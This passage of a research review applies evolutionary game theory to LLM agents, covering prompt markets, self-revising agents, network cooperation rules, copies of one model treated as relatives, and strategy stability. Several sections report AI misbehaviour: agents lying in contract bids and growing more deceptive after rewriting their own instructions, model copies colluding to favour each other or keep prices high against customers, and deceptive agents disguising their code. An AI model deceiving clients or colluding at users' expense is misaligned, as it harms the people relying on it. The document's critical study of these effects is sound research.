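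If this correlation were entirely heritable, selection that lowered token use by one standard deviation would lower accuracy by 0.82 standard deviations. Accuracy could fall even in a market that rewarded both accuracy and low token use. For example, if β is 0.5 for accuracy and −1 for token use, in the same units, accuracy changes by 0.5 − 0.82 = −0.32. Pilgrim and colleagues propose a market with mixed incentives as a follow-up.

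However, 0.82 is a correlation between traits of the same agents, while G concerns what parents pass to their offspring. A researcher could estimate G by comparing the token use of parents with the accuracy of the agents that inherited their rewritten prompts. The published prompts and lineages may make this possible. The equation also covers only measured traits, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out. If the prompts varied in a third trait that affected survival, its effects would be wrongly attributed to the measured traits. The equation also has no term for mutation bias, which in this experiment may have been about as large as the effect of selection on accuracy in the accuracy market.

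The experiment shows that two simple payment rules are enough to drive the same model's prompts in opposite directions, but not that real markets do this. The researchers chose the prices, the bankruptcy rule and the copying rule after a pilot in which they adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Real customers wouldn't keep paying 100 units for answers if they could tell that nine in ten were wrong. The result is therefore most relevant to work whose price buyers see but whose quality they rarely check, such as summaries of long documents.

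### Agents that revise their own instructions

Many developers now let agents rewrite themselves based on their results. In *Agents of Change* (2025), agents that repeatedly refined their own prompts and code played the board game Settlers of Catan better than agents that stayed the same. Such agents change in response to experience and pass on the traits they acquire.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of revision in a competition for contracts. In 50 scenarios, two agents received private descriptions of what they could deliver and made bids to a client. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bids, while a second instance of GPT-4o also saw the private descriptions and counted false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed both agents' statements and the rewards, then rewrote its own system instructions.

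The following figures are averages over six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in sessions where the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously when agents evolve under competition, although their agents were already deceptive in most sessions before any revision. The agents' win rate then rose more than sixfold, while the number of false claims rose by about a tenth. These counts can't establish whether the agents learned to lie more convincingly, as the paper argues, or to write better bids in general.

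Revision towards honesty also worked for winning contracts, with Gemini winning every bid afterwards. The paper reports that Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session after this revision, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided one. It interprets the increase as extra rhetorical effort, but it defines this number as a count of falsehoods, so it's doubtful whether these agents became honest at all. The claim that deceptive strategies transfer better than honest ones is based on tests in nine new scenarios.

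The paper also calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. Testing that claim would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceivers and checking whether the newcomers earn less. A win rate after one revision isn't enough to establish this. The unguided revision, which the paper labels "Neutral", isn't a neutral control either, because those agents also saw their rewards.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms in writing and vote on them, and the winning text goes to every agent at once. The definition of an ESS, by contrast, assumes that newcomers start out rare. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, self-interested agents revise their own written skills and decide whether to use part of a fixed token budget to study a peer's. These populations did no better than independent learners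 with the same budget, so directed change doesn't guarantee that good ideas accumulate.

### Why directed change breaks the equation

In the replicator-mutator equation, payoffs determine how many copies a type leaves, and the mutation matrix Q separately determines which types those copies become. The two effects are no longer separate when an agent revises its strategy because of its payoff, since Q then depends on payoffs too.

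Under Schlag's imitation rule, agents stay in place and revise their strategies, but the population follows the replicator equation, exactly as it would if selection were replacing agents. Measuring each strategy's share more precisely therefore wouldn't reveal which process was at work.

This doesn't affect how well the shares can be forecast, but it matters to anyone who wants to intervene. Hiding the payoffs from the agents would stop revision of this kind but not the selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, where the agents knew nothing to begin with. Protecting poor performers from bankruptcy would stop that selection but not the revision.

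An agent that reasons can also come up with a strategy that nobody uses yet, so a strategy no longer needs existing users to spread. In a population of cooperators, every agent could realise in the same round that defecting scores 5 instead of 3, and invasion by a rare mutant would describe that change poorly.

### Three repairs

The simplest fix is a neutral control that keeps the same model, instructions and number of replacements but makes survival random. Experiments with agents that see results also need a second control, in which the agents receive shuffled results unrelated to how they played. Combining real or random survival with real or shuffled results gives four conditions.

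| | No results, or shuffled ones | Real results |
|---|---|---|
| Random survival | Mutation bias | Mutation bias and directed revision |
| Survival by payoff | Mutation bias and selection | All three |

Pilgrim and colleagues ran both cells in the left-hand column. Vallinder and Hughes ran only the bottom-right cell, where all three causes operate at once. The agents in Ying and colleagues' study saw real results and were not replaced, which corresponds to the top-right cell. An experiment with all four cells could show how much each cause contributes, and whether selection still adds anything once agents can revise themselves.

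The second repair is to measure Q instead of assuming it. A researcher can sort prompts or strategies into types, have the model rewrite each type many times and count how often each type results. If the true probability of a change is 5%, it takes about 475 rewrites to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. The researcher should then check the estimated Q against a long chain of rewrites without selection, as Gurkan and colleagues recommend for choosing prompts. If the estimate predicts 80% elaborate prompts and the chain settles at 95%, the two categories are too crude, perhaps because some elaborate prompts are much harder to shorten than others.

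A measured table of how often a model asked to improve an aggressive strategy returns a cooperative one can also be used in the simulations of small populations. Willis and colleagues' Moran process had no mutation, so one attitude always took over. With mutation rates from such a table, the same calculation would give the long-run share of each attitude.

One table isn't enough for agents that respond to results, so the third repair is to model the direction of change. The researcher can measure how the probabilities in Q vary with the payoffs shown to the model, then put this relationship into the equation. A better starting point than random mutation is the rule that goes back to Brown and von Neumann, which lets players adopt unused strategies. However, the rule assumes that players judge payoffs correctly, and language models often misjudge them.

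Even this fix works only if the revision rule stays the same. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that can also rewrite their own revision rule, so their mutation table evolves too. A model can still represent this if each type includes both a strategy and a rule for revising it, but the number of types then grows very quickly, and a mutation table measured last month may describe a revision rule that the agents no longer use.

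## Population structure: groups, networks and copies of one model

Adami, Schossau and Hintze point out in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* (2014) that the replicator equation assumes random mixing, so offspring land anywhere in the population rather than among their own kind. AI agents rarely mix so evenly. A company's agents deal mostly with one another, a purchasing agent contacts the same suppliers every week, and users hear about assistants from people they know. These patterns can reverse the outcome of a game even if the payoffs stay the same, because they affect who receives the benefits of cooperation.

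### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Suppose a cooperator gives up a payoff of c to give its partner a benefit of b, while a defector gives nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever b is larger than c. When agents are matched at random, cooperators and defectors receive help equally often, but only cooperators lose c by giving it, so defectors always have a higher average payoff.

Assortment, the tendency of agents of the same type to meet each other more often than chance would have it, changes this. Say that an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, whatever the value of x. Cooperators therefore receive rb more than defectors on average and pay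 c more, so they spread if

rb > c.

Biologists know this as Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, r is relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. A gene that makes an animal help its siblings can spread because the siblings are likely to carry the same gene. This mechanism is called kin selection. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists it alongside direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection.

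Suppose b is 3, c is 1 and 10% of the population are cooperators. Under random matching, a cooperator earns 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 and a defector earns 0.3. If r is 0.5, a cooperator meets another cooperator 55% of the time and earns 0.65, while a defector meets a cooperator 5% of the time and earns 0.15. Cooperators then spread, as they do for any r above one third.

The rule is this simple only because helping lowers the helper's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. Cooperators can then spread when rare if r is above one third, but they replace all the defectors only if r is above one half. When r is 0.4, cooperators settle at one third of the population.

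### The network rule

A fixed network creates assortment by itself if agents copy their neighbours, because copies then end up next to their originals. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out how much this helps. Each agent in their model has k neighbours and plays with all of them. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, who receives b. At every step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant place with a copy of themselves, in proportion to their fitness. Selection then favours cooperation if

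b/c > k.

The reason is that cooperators cluster slightly. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among any k − 1 of its neighbours than a defector has. The dead agent treated the cooperators and defectors bordering the vacant place alike, so any difference in what they receive comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. On average, a cooperator receives b more than a defector from these neighbours, but it gives up c for each of its k neighbours, so it earns more than the defector if b is greater than kc.

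With four neighbours, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the cooperator comes out ahead by 5 − 4 = 1. In a population of 100 where fitness is 0.99 plus 0.01 times the payoff, the paper's approximation implies that a lone cooperator takes over about 1.5% of the time, compared with 1% by chance alone. If the benefit is 3, the figure falls to about 0.5%. The rule therefore predicts whether selection favours cooperation, but not what percentage of agents will be cooperating at any moment.

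The rule requires the population to be much larger than the number of neighbours and selection to be weak, meaning that payoffs change fitness only slightly. The result also depends on how agents replace one another.

| Update rule | Selection favours cooperation if | With four neighbours and a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth: a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for its place | b/c > k | b > 4 |
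| Imitation: a random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to payoffs | b/c > k + 2 | b > 6 |
| Birth-death: a successful agent puts a copy in place of a random neighbour | Never | Never |

Birth-death updating does not favour cooperation because a cooperator competes directly with the defector next to it. That defector receives b from the cooperator, which cancels the benefit the cooperator gets from its extra cooperating neighbour and leaves the cooperator at a disadvantage of kc. The same calculation applies to agents that compare themselves with one neighbour at a time under the Fermi rule, so researchers who put such agents on a network should not expect the b/c > k rule to apply when selection is weak.

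Death-birth updating could describe firms whose software contracts expire at random and who then choose a new agent from those their trading partners use. Birth-death updating could describe a program that overwrites a partner's agent with a copy of itself. The same network and payoffs can support cooperation under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k, the number of neighbours, with an "effective degree" for networks where some connections matter more than others. An agent with 100 contacts that sends nearly all its requests to three of them has an effective degree far below 100. Under strong selection, variation in the number of neighbours matters as well as the average. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* cites evidence that cooperation then survives much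 better on networks where a few members have many more neighbours than the rest.

For games in which costs and benefits don't simply add up, Ohtsuki and colleagues give a longer condition. Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, S for a lone cooperator, T for a lone defector and P when both defect. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, selection favours a lone cooperator if

25R + 23S > 13T + 35P.

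The payoff for mutual cooperation, R, counts almost twice as much as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, T, because cooperators tend to be next to each other. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours, the left side of the condition is 75 and the right side is 100, so four neighbours are too many for the network to favour cooperation. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) also cites a finding by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli that spatial structure can inhibit cooperation in some games.

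### Groups of four and groups of 64

Agents can also meet in groups, where one agent's choice affects everyone at once. Willis and colleagues compared small and large groups in their simulation of 512 users who imitate each other's choice of model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and attitude (Collective or Selfish). For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude, then turned them into code. A user's assistant played one of the strategies that the user's current model had written for the user's current attitude.

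Every game lasted 20 rounds. In each round, each agent cooperated or defected, knowing only how many of the others had cooperated in earlier rounds.

- In the public goods game, a cooperator puts one unit into a pool and a defector keeps it. The pool doubles, and everyone gets an equal share.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Defectors also keep the unit they didn't contribute.
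- In the common pool game, agents harvest a shared stock, and defectors take twice as much as cooperators. The stock recovers fully if everyone cooperates, but a single round in which everyone defects destroys it for good.

In each generation, the program formed random groups until every user had played four games. Each user then compared total payoffs with one random user from the whole population and used the Fermi rule to decide whether to imitate them. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% when the group earns the lowest total the game allows and 100% when it earns the highest.

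| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, Selfish users of GPT made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common pool game, Selfish users of Claude were the most common type, at 38%. When small groups played the common pool game, 84% of users chose Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes.

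The Collective share is a poor measure of cooperation because it measures how many users chose the Collective instruction, not how the resulting strategies behave. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection intensity β from 1 to 4, the Collective share in small common pool groups fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Selfish users of Gemini had taken over, and Gemini's Selfish strategies maintain the stock well in groups of four. The wording of the instruction also affected the strategies. The researchers used four synonyms for each attitude, and in the common pool game, the strategies that all three models wrote for the word "collective" were more like the Selfish strategies than the other Collective ones.

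### Does group selection explain the difference?

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept the Collective attitude common in small groups. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective users. If these groups do much better than others, the attitude can spread even though most Collective users in mixed groups do worse than Selfish ones. When half the population is Collective, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four is entirely Collective, while a group of 64 practically never is.

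In the simulation, groups break up after each game, and users can imitate anyone in the population. In the usual models of group selection, by contrast, members reproduce within lasting groups, and successful groups grow, split and replace others. The simulation also has no assortment, because groups form at random and a Collective user is therefore no more likely than a Selfish user to have Collective companions.

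One of the paper's tests also provides evidence against lucky groups as the cause. Willis and colleagues explain that with few games per generation, a user's total payoff depends partly on luck in the groups they join, while many games average this out. When they raised the number of games from four to 16, the Collective shares in small groups were 40%, 19% and 54%, almost the same as before. This makes sense because β was 1 and payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, where the Fermi curve is nearly straight, so a lucky game helps an attitude spread only as much as it raises the attitude's average payoff.

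Selection may also have done little to favour the Collective attitude. Mutation treats both attitudes alike, so drift without selection would give an average Collective share of 50%. In the small public goods groups, the share was 53% when β was 0.25, 40% when it was 1 and 18% when it was 4. In groups of 64, the shares were 23%, 11% and 4%. Stronger selection (higher β) therefore made the attitude rarer at both group sizes. The Collective share was clearly above 50% only in the common pool game, at the two lower values of β.

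A simpler explanation is that the incentives changed with group size. The public goods multiplier was always 2, so a contributor's own return on a unit was 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four and 2/64 = 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss per unit therefore rose from 0.5 to 0.97. The rules of the other games also imply that one agent has less influence in a larger group.

| What one agent's choice changes | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
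|---|---|---|
| Public goods: own return per unit contributed | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Collective risk: chance that own contribution decides the outcome, if each of the others contributes half the time | 38% | 10% |
| Common pool: fall in the next round's stock if one agent defects and the rest cooperate | 16% | 1% |

Hamilton's rule gives the assortment, r, that unconditional contributors would need in the public goods game. In a group of four, a contributor loses 0.5 and the three others gain 1.5 in total, so r must exceed one third. In a group of 64, a contributor loses 0.97 and the others gain 1.97 in total, so r must exceed 0.49. Random groups have an r of about zero, so unconditional contributors should lose in small groups as well as large ones.

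However, the strategies were mostly conditional, and reciprocity works better in small groups. Gemini's Collective strategies for the public goods game came closest to a rule that contributes only if all three opponents did so in the previous round. Four agents that follow this rule and start by contributing earn 2 each per round. An agent that stops contributing earns 2.5 once and then 1 per round, because the others stop too. So groups of four Collective agents may matter, as Willis and colleagues say, but through their effect on each member's own average payoff. In a group of 64, the equivalent rule would require all 63 others to contribute, so a single defector would end cooperation.

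To separate the effects of group size and incentive, an experiment would need to test several multipliers at each group size. Keeping a contributor's return at 0.5 in a group of 64 requires a multiplier of 32, which also raises the value of full cooperation from 2 to 32 per agent. Lowering the return to about 0.03 in a group of four would not work, because the multiplier would be 0.125 and contributing would destroy value. The combination that Willis and colleagues chose is realistic for some resources, such as their example of an online service with limited capacity, where each additional assistant has less influence on whether the service slows down for everyone.

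Population structure might improve the results in large populations. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) uses approximations which suggest that networks support cooperation better than random mixing in a large class of multiplayer games. But its model uses death-birth updating, while the users in the simulation compare themselves with one person at a time.

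### Language models on networks

In three experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents played cooperation games on networks. Successful strategies didn't replace others in any of these experiments, so they don't strictly test the network rule, but they do show whether the rule would have predicted the agents' behaviour.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) connected eight agents, two running on each of Mistral, Llama3, Gemma3 and Phi3. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2. After each of the 16 rounds, agents could drop or add connections. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) gave 50 agents running on a small Llama model different personalities and had them play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz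 de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment using 625 agents on a square lattice. Mutual cooperation paid each agent 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and cooperating with a defector or mutual defection paid nothing.

| Experiment | Average neighbours at the start | Does the network rule favour cooperation? | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fardnia and colleagues, small-world network | 6.25 | No | 66% |
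| Fardnia and colleagues, scale-free network | 3.5 | No | 70% |
| Fardnia and colleagues, random network | 2.5 | No | 76% |
| Qiu, regular network | 4 | No (75 against 100) | Both agents cooperated in 48% of pairings |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, lattice | 4 | Yes (175 against 130) | 29%, after an early decline |

Cooperation was common in the two experiments where the rule predicts that it shouldn't spread, and it declined in the third, where the rule predicts that it should. These results reflect habits that the models brought with them, so they don't refute the rule, which describes how copying changes a population. Mistral agents, for example, cooperated in every round on all three networks when they played only with each other.

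In the experiment by Fardnia and colleagues, cooperation rose as the number of neighbours fell, which is the direction the rule predicts. They attribute this to the random wiring of the network that had the fewest connections. But the number of connections changed along with the wiring, and each extra neighbour also increased what an agent had to give up to cooperate, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The ability to drop partners is another difference, because the rule assumes fixed connections.

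Qiu's networks all had about four neighbours per agent, which makes them easier to compare. Over 20 rounds, the mutual cooperation rate was 48% on the regular network, 42% on a scale-free network, where a few agents have many connections, and 37% on a small-world network with half its connections rewired at random. Qiu argues that tight local clusters protect cooperators, while long-range shortcuts expose them to exploitation. The paper's measurements don't fit this explanation well, because the regular network had the lowest clustering coefficient of the four networks tested, at 0.09, while a lightly rewired network had a coefficient of 0.34 and slightly less cooperation.

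Qiu also changed the personalities of the best-connected 10% of agents on the scale-free network. Mutual cooperation was 67% when these hubs had a sociable, considerate personality and 28% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one. Part of this difference arises because hubs play many more games than other agents, so their behavior has more weight in the overall rate. The result still suggests that a prompt's position in a network can matter as much as the number of agents that use it.

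Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues provide the best comparison because they included a control in which the connections changed every round. If lasting neighbourhoods help cooperators, cooperation should be higher when the connections stay fixed. It was higher on a fixed lattice (29% compared with 24%) but lower on a fixed uneven network, where agents had between two and 16 neighbours (31% compared with 36%). They conclude that their agents, like the people in the original experiment, showed no network reciprocity. They ran these tests on a version of Llama 4, which they chose from nine models because its cooperation rate was closest to the human rate. The other models behaved very differently.

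People also tend to cooperate less on networks than evolutionary models predict. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reported this from a lattice experiment with 400 players. A fixed network can still sometimes increase cooperation, even when agents don't copy their neighbours. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated agents with two neighbours that learned from rewards. The agents cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6, but not when it was 2.

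Testing the rule on language models would require adding selection. After a few rounds, the experimenter could replace a random agent with one that uses a neighbour's system prompt, choosing each neighbour with probability proportional to its fitness. Comparing fixed and shuffled networks would show whether cooperative prompts form clusters and whether those clusters help the prompts spread.

### When copies of one model act like relatives

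Agents described as "copies" may have the same ancestry, make the same choices or work for the same principal (the person or company they act for). These similarities have different effects, so two instances of one model may not be perfect relatives, with an r of 1. If they were, Hamilton's rule would favour helping each other whenever b exceeds c.

Shared ancestry matters in biology because an animal that helps its sibling helps copies of its own genes to reproduce. Helping another instance of the same model has a similar effect only if it leads to more copies of the weights or persuades more users to choose the model. The model's instances must also receive this help more often than its rivals do. If 90% of agents run on one model and all agents meet at random, the model's own instances and agents on other models both meet that model 90% of the time. The relevant relatedness is the difference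 between these two rates, which is zero. If the model helps everyone it meets, its rivals benefit just as much without having to help anyone.

A model can create assortment by helping only its own copies, if they can recognise each other, for example by reading each other's code. Suppose a fifth of all users have such a model, and each copy gives up 1 to give another copy 3. Under random matching, these users gain an average of 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 per meeting from this help, and everyone else gains nothing. The model therefore attracts more users, even though many of its users may be rivals.

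If one of these users adds an instruction to accept help but never give it, and the other instances can't detect this, that user earns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Other users then copy the instruction, and help among the copies gradually disappears. Relatedness therefore depends on what is inherited. The instances have identical weights, but if users copy system prompts, two instances with different prompts are unrelated in the trait that selection acts on. In Qiu's experiment, agents with the same weights played in pairs and cooperated 22% of the time when prompted to have "thinking" personalities, compared with 76% for "feeling" personalities.

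Copies may also make the same choices because they receive similar inputs. In the experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, individual agents' cooperation rates on the lattice had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. Similar behavior isn't necessarily cooperative, however, and these agents defected 71% of the time.

Having copies as neighbours didn't reliably increase cooperation in the experiment by Fardnia and colleagues. On the small-world network, Gemma3 agents cooperated 19% of the time among copies of themselves and 44% in mixed groups, while the rates for Phi3 agents were 32% and 28%. The paper's sample prompt doesn't include which model the neighbours use, so the agents had no obvious way to favour their copies. Gemma3's higher rate in mixed groups may be explained by the presence of Mistral and Llama3, which were highly cooperative.

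Correlated choices act like relatedness only if a change in one agent comes with a change in its partner. A developer who updates a model changes both sides of every interaction between its instances, and so can compare the results when they all help each other with the results when none do. A user who edits one agent's prompt changes only that agent's side. Models from different companies may also make the same choices because they were trained on similar text. If two such models both defect whenever a prompt mentions competition, their choices match perfectly, but updating one to cooperate will not make the other help it more.

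Matching choices can be harmful when agents need to do different things. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury of −6, two agents that independently play hawk two thirds of the time each earn 2/3 on average. If they are copies that always make the same random choice, both play hawk two thirds of the time and get −1 each, and both play dove the rest of the time and get 2 each, so their average is zero.

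The simplest case is a shared principal. If one company owns two agents, and one gives up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 3, the company is 2 units better off. It should want its agents to help each other whenever the recipient's gain, b, exceeds the helper's loss, c, whether or not they run on the same model. This is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness r of 1. The cells of an animal's body cooperate for a similar reason, since they all depend on the same animal to reproduce.

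This works only if the company selects agents by their combined results. If it ranks them individually and copies the prompts of the highest earners, it favours agents that accept help and give none, even though it owns them all. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents in their market according to individual balances, so an agent that spent money to help another would have put its own prompt at risk of being replaced.

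Copies of a model that serve rival users do not gain a common interest by sharing weights. Suppose two transport firms use the same model to bid for one contract. One firm's gain is the other's loss, so a firm whose agent holds back to help the other copy is worse off and has a reason to switch models. The developer's interests may differ because it earns fees from both firms. If it chooses the next version by total revenue from all users, selection could favour some forms of help between copies that individual users would reject.

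Rival users can also gain from cooperation between their agents at other people's expense. If two shops use copies of one model to set prices, and both copies keep prices high, both shops earn more and their customers pay more. Shared weights may make it easier for the agents to settle on the same high price, but each shop can still earn more by instructing its own agent to charge slightly less than the other.

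## Stability when the rivals can learn, read code or be replaced

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists rare rivals, but the definition leaves open which rivals count. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma this hardly matters, because an agent can only cooperate, defect or choose between them at random, and defecting always earns more. When the game repeats, the number of possible strategies is unlimited, so a strategy that resists every rival on a short list may lose to one missing from the list. With AI agents the list is even harder to complete, because agents can learn in different ways or read a rival's program before they play, and providers can replace whole models.

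### Why Tit-for-Tat is not stable

Tit-for-Tat became famous around 1980, when it won two of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton showed that no defecting strategy can invade a population of Tit-for-Tat agents if matches tend to last long enough, and they took this as evidence that reciprocity is stable. But Boyd and Lorberbaum argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) that no strategy without random choices is an ESS in this game. According to Brembs's review *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (1996), their proof applies whenever the probability of another round is high enough, which means above one third for the usual payoffs. In 1994, Lorberbaum extended the proof to strategies that make random choices.

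The reason is that some rivals tie with Tit-for-Tat. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, and each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. The expected totals are:

| Payoff to | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

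A lone defector among Tit-for-Tat agents earns 14 while they earn 30, so it dies out. A lone unconditional cooperator earns 30, the same as everyone else, so selection has no effect on its share. Its share rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

Drift can leave the population open to defectors. If unconditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, a rare defector earns 14 + 36y, which exceeds the 30 that the other agents earn once y is above 44%. Defectors then start to spread, but the replicator equation shows that they don't always win. If unconditional cooperators start at 80%, defectors grow to nearly 80% of the population, run out of agents to exploit, and are almost entirely replaced by Tit-for-Tat. If unconditional cooperators start above 89%, too few Tit-for-Tat agents remain to recover, and defectors take over.

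García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because defectors could not have invaded without the harmless cooperators who came before them.

Two rare rivals can also succeed together without drift. Brembs illustrates this with Tit-for-Two-Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Tit-for-Tat earns about 23.7 per match against Suspicious Tit-for-Tat because the two take turns defecting. Tit-for-Two-Tats earns 27 against it because it ignores the first defection, so both cooperate from the second round. Tit-for-Two-Tats therefore has an advantage over Tit-for-Tat if mutation keeps producing a few suspicious agents.

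Unconditional defection has the same weakness. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat never cooperates with defectors or with copies of itself, so it can drift into a population of defectors. Once it makes up more than about 10% of the population, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds and then copies its partner can invade, and cooperation returns.

García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 small programs. Mutations could add, delete or change instructions, and a program could grow to any length. Average payoffs rose and fell as cooperation spread and collapsed. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria but never stayed at one permanently. García and van Veelen report that indirect invasions caused more than 80% of the departures in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

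They conclude that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles, because the theory covers every deterministic strategy, including ones that no computer can run. Which mutants appear, and how often, matters more than how clever the strategies are. In populations of language-model agents, this depends on the biases of the model that rewrites the strategies.

### What happens when something breaks the tie

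Tit-for-Tat ties with unconditional cooperation only as long as nobody defects. If agents sometimes defect by mistake, the two strategies earn different payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a later paper by Boyd, shows that a strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, so the 1987 result doesn't rule out stability for agents that make errors. Tit-for-Tat doesn't meet this condition, because after one mistaken defection two Tit-for-Tat agents keep retaliating in turn, and either would earn more by forgiving the other. Unconditional defection does meet it, so an ESS need not be cooperative.

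A preference for simplicity can also break the tie. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) assumes that players prefer the simpler of two strategies that earn the same. Tit-for-Tat has to track its partner's last move and unconditional cooperation doesn't, so unconditional cooperators spread by selection and not just by drift, which then allows defectors to spread. No program is simpler than one that always defects, so nothing that ties with it can replace it. Volij proves that it is the only ESS under this assumption. A company that switches to a cheaper agent whenever the results are equal follows the same rule. While everyone cooperates, it would see no benefit in paying for an agent that can retaliate.

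### The secret handshake

Rivals missing from the list can also help a population out of a bad equilibrium. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson showed how this can happen in games with several evolutionarily stable strategies that have different payoffs. He introduced a mutant that sends a signal without lowering its own payoff. The mutant plays the old equilibrium strategy with agents that don't signal and the better one with agents that do.

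In the Stag Hunt with the same payoffs as before, an ordinary stag hunter in a population of hare hunters earns 1 while the others earn 2, so it dies out. Now suppose a mutant gives a signal and hunts stag only with agents that also give it. It earns 2 with hare hunters and 6 with another mutant. If mutants make up a share m of the population, they average 2 + 4m, which is more than the hare hunters' 2 however rare the mutants are. Hare hunting is therefore stable against ordinary stag hunters but not against these mutants.

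An agent could cheat by giving the signal and then hunting hares. It would earn 5 from each honest signaller, while honest signallers earn 6 from each other. Cheats therefore earn less than honest signallers as long as the honest ones outnumber them.

The handshake doesn't last in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents that signal and then defect earn more than honest signallers, just as undetected free riders do among copies of one model. Robson's argument requires the better outcome to be stable on its own, and mutual cooperation in a single round isn't.

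Language-model agents could use an unusual phrase as a signal, but it would work only while other agents don't use it. If a hare hunter used the phrase, a mutant could mistake the hare hunter for a fellow signaller and hunt stag alone.

### Agents that read each other's programs

A cheat that copies a phrase still can't hide what it will do from a partner that reads and understands its program. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

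The simplest cooperative program compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns 3 against its own copy, while any program with a different text earns at most 1 against it. This makes cooperation stable in a game where only defection was stable before. The cooperation is fragile, however, because two versions of the program that differ by a single space defect against each other.

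*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, from December 2025, examines whether language models can do better than this. The three types of Kimi-K2 agent in its main experiments have different objectives in their prompts:

- Payoff-maximising agents try to get the highest score they can and to defend it.
- Cooperative agents also want a high score, but without deceiving or harming the opponent. They may defend themselves against exploitation.
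- Deceptive agents want a high score and may mislead the opponent, including through the appearance of their code.

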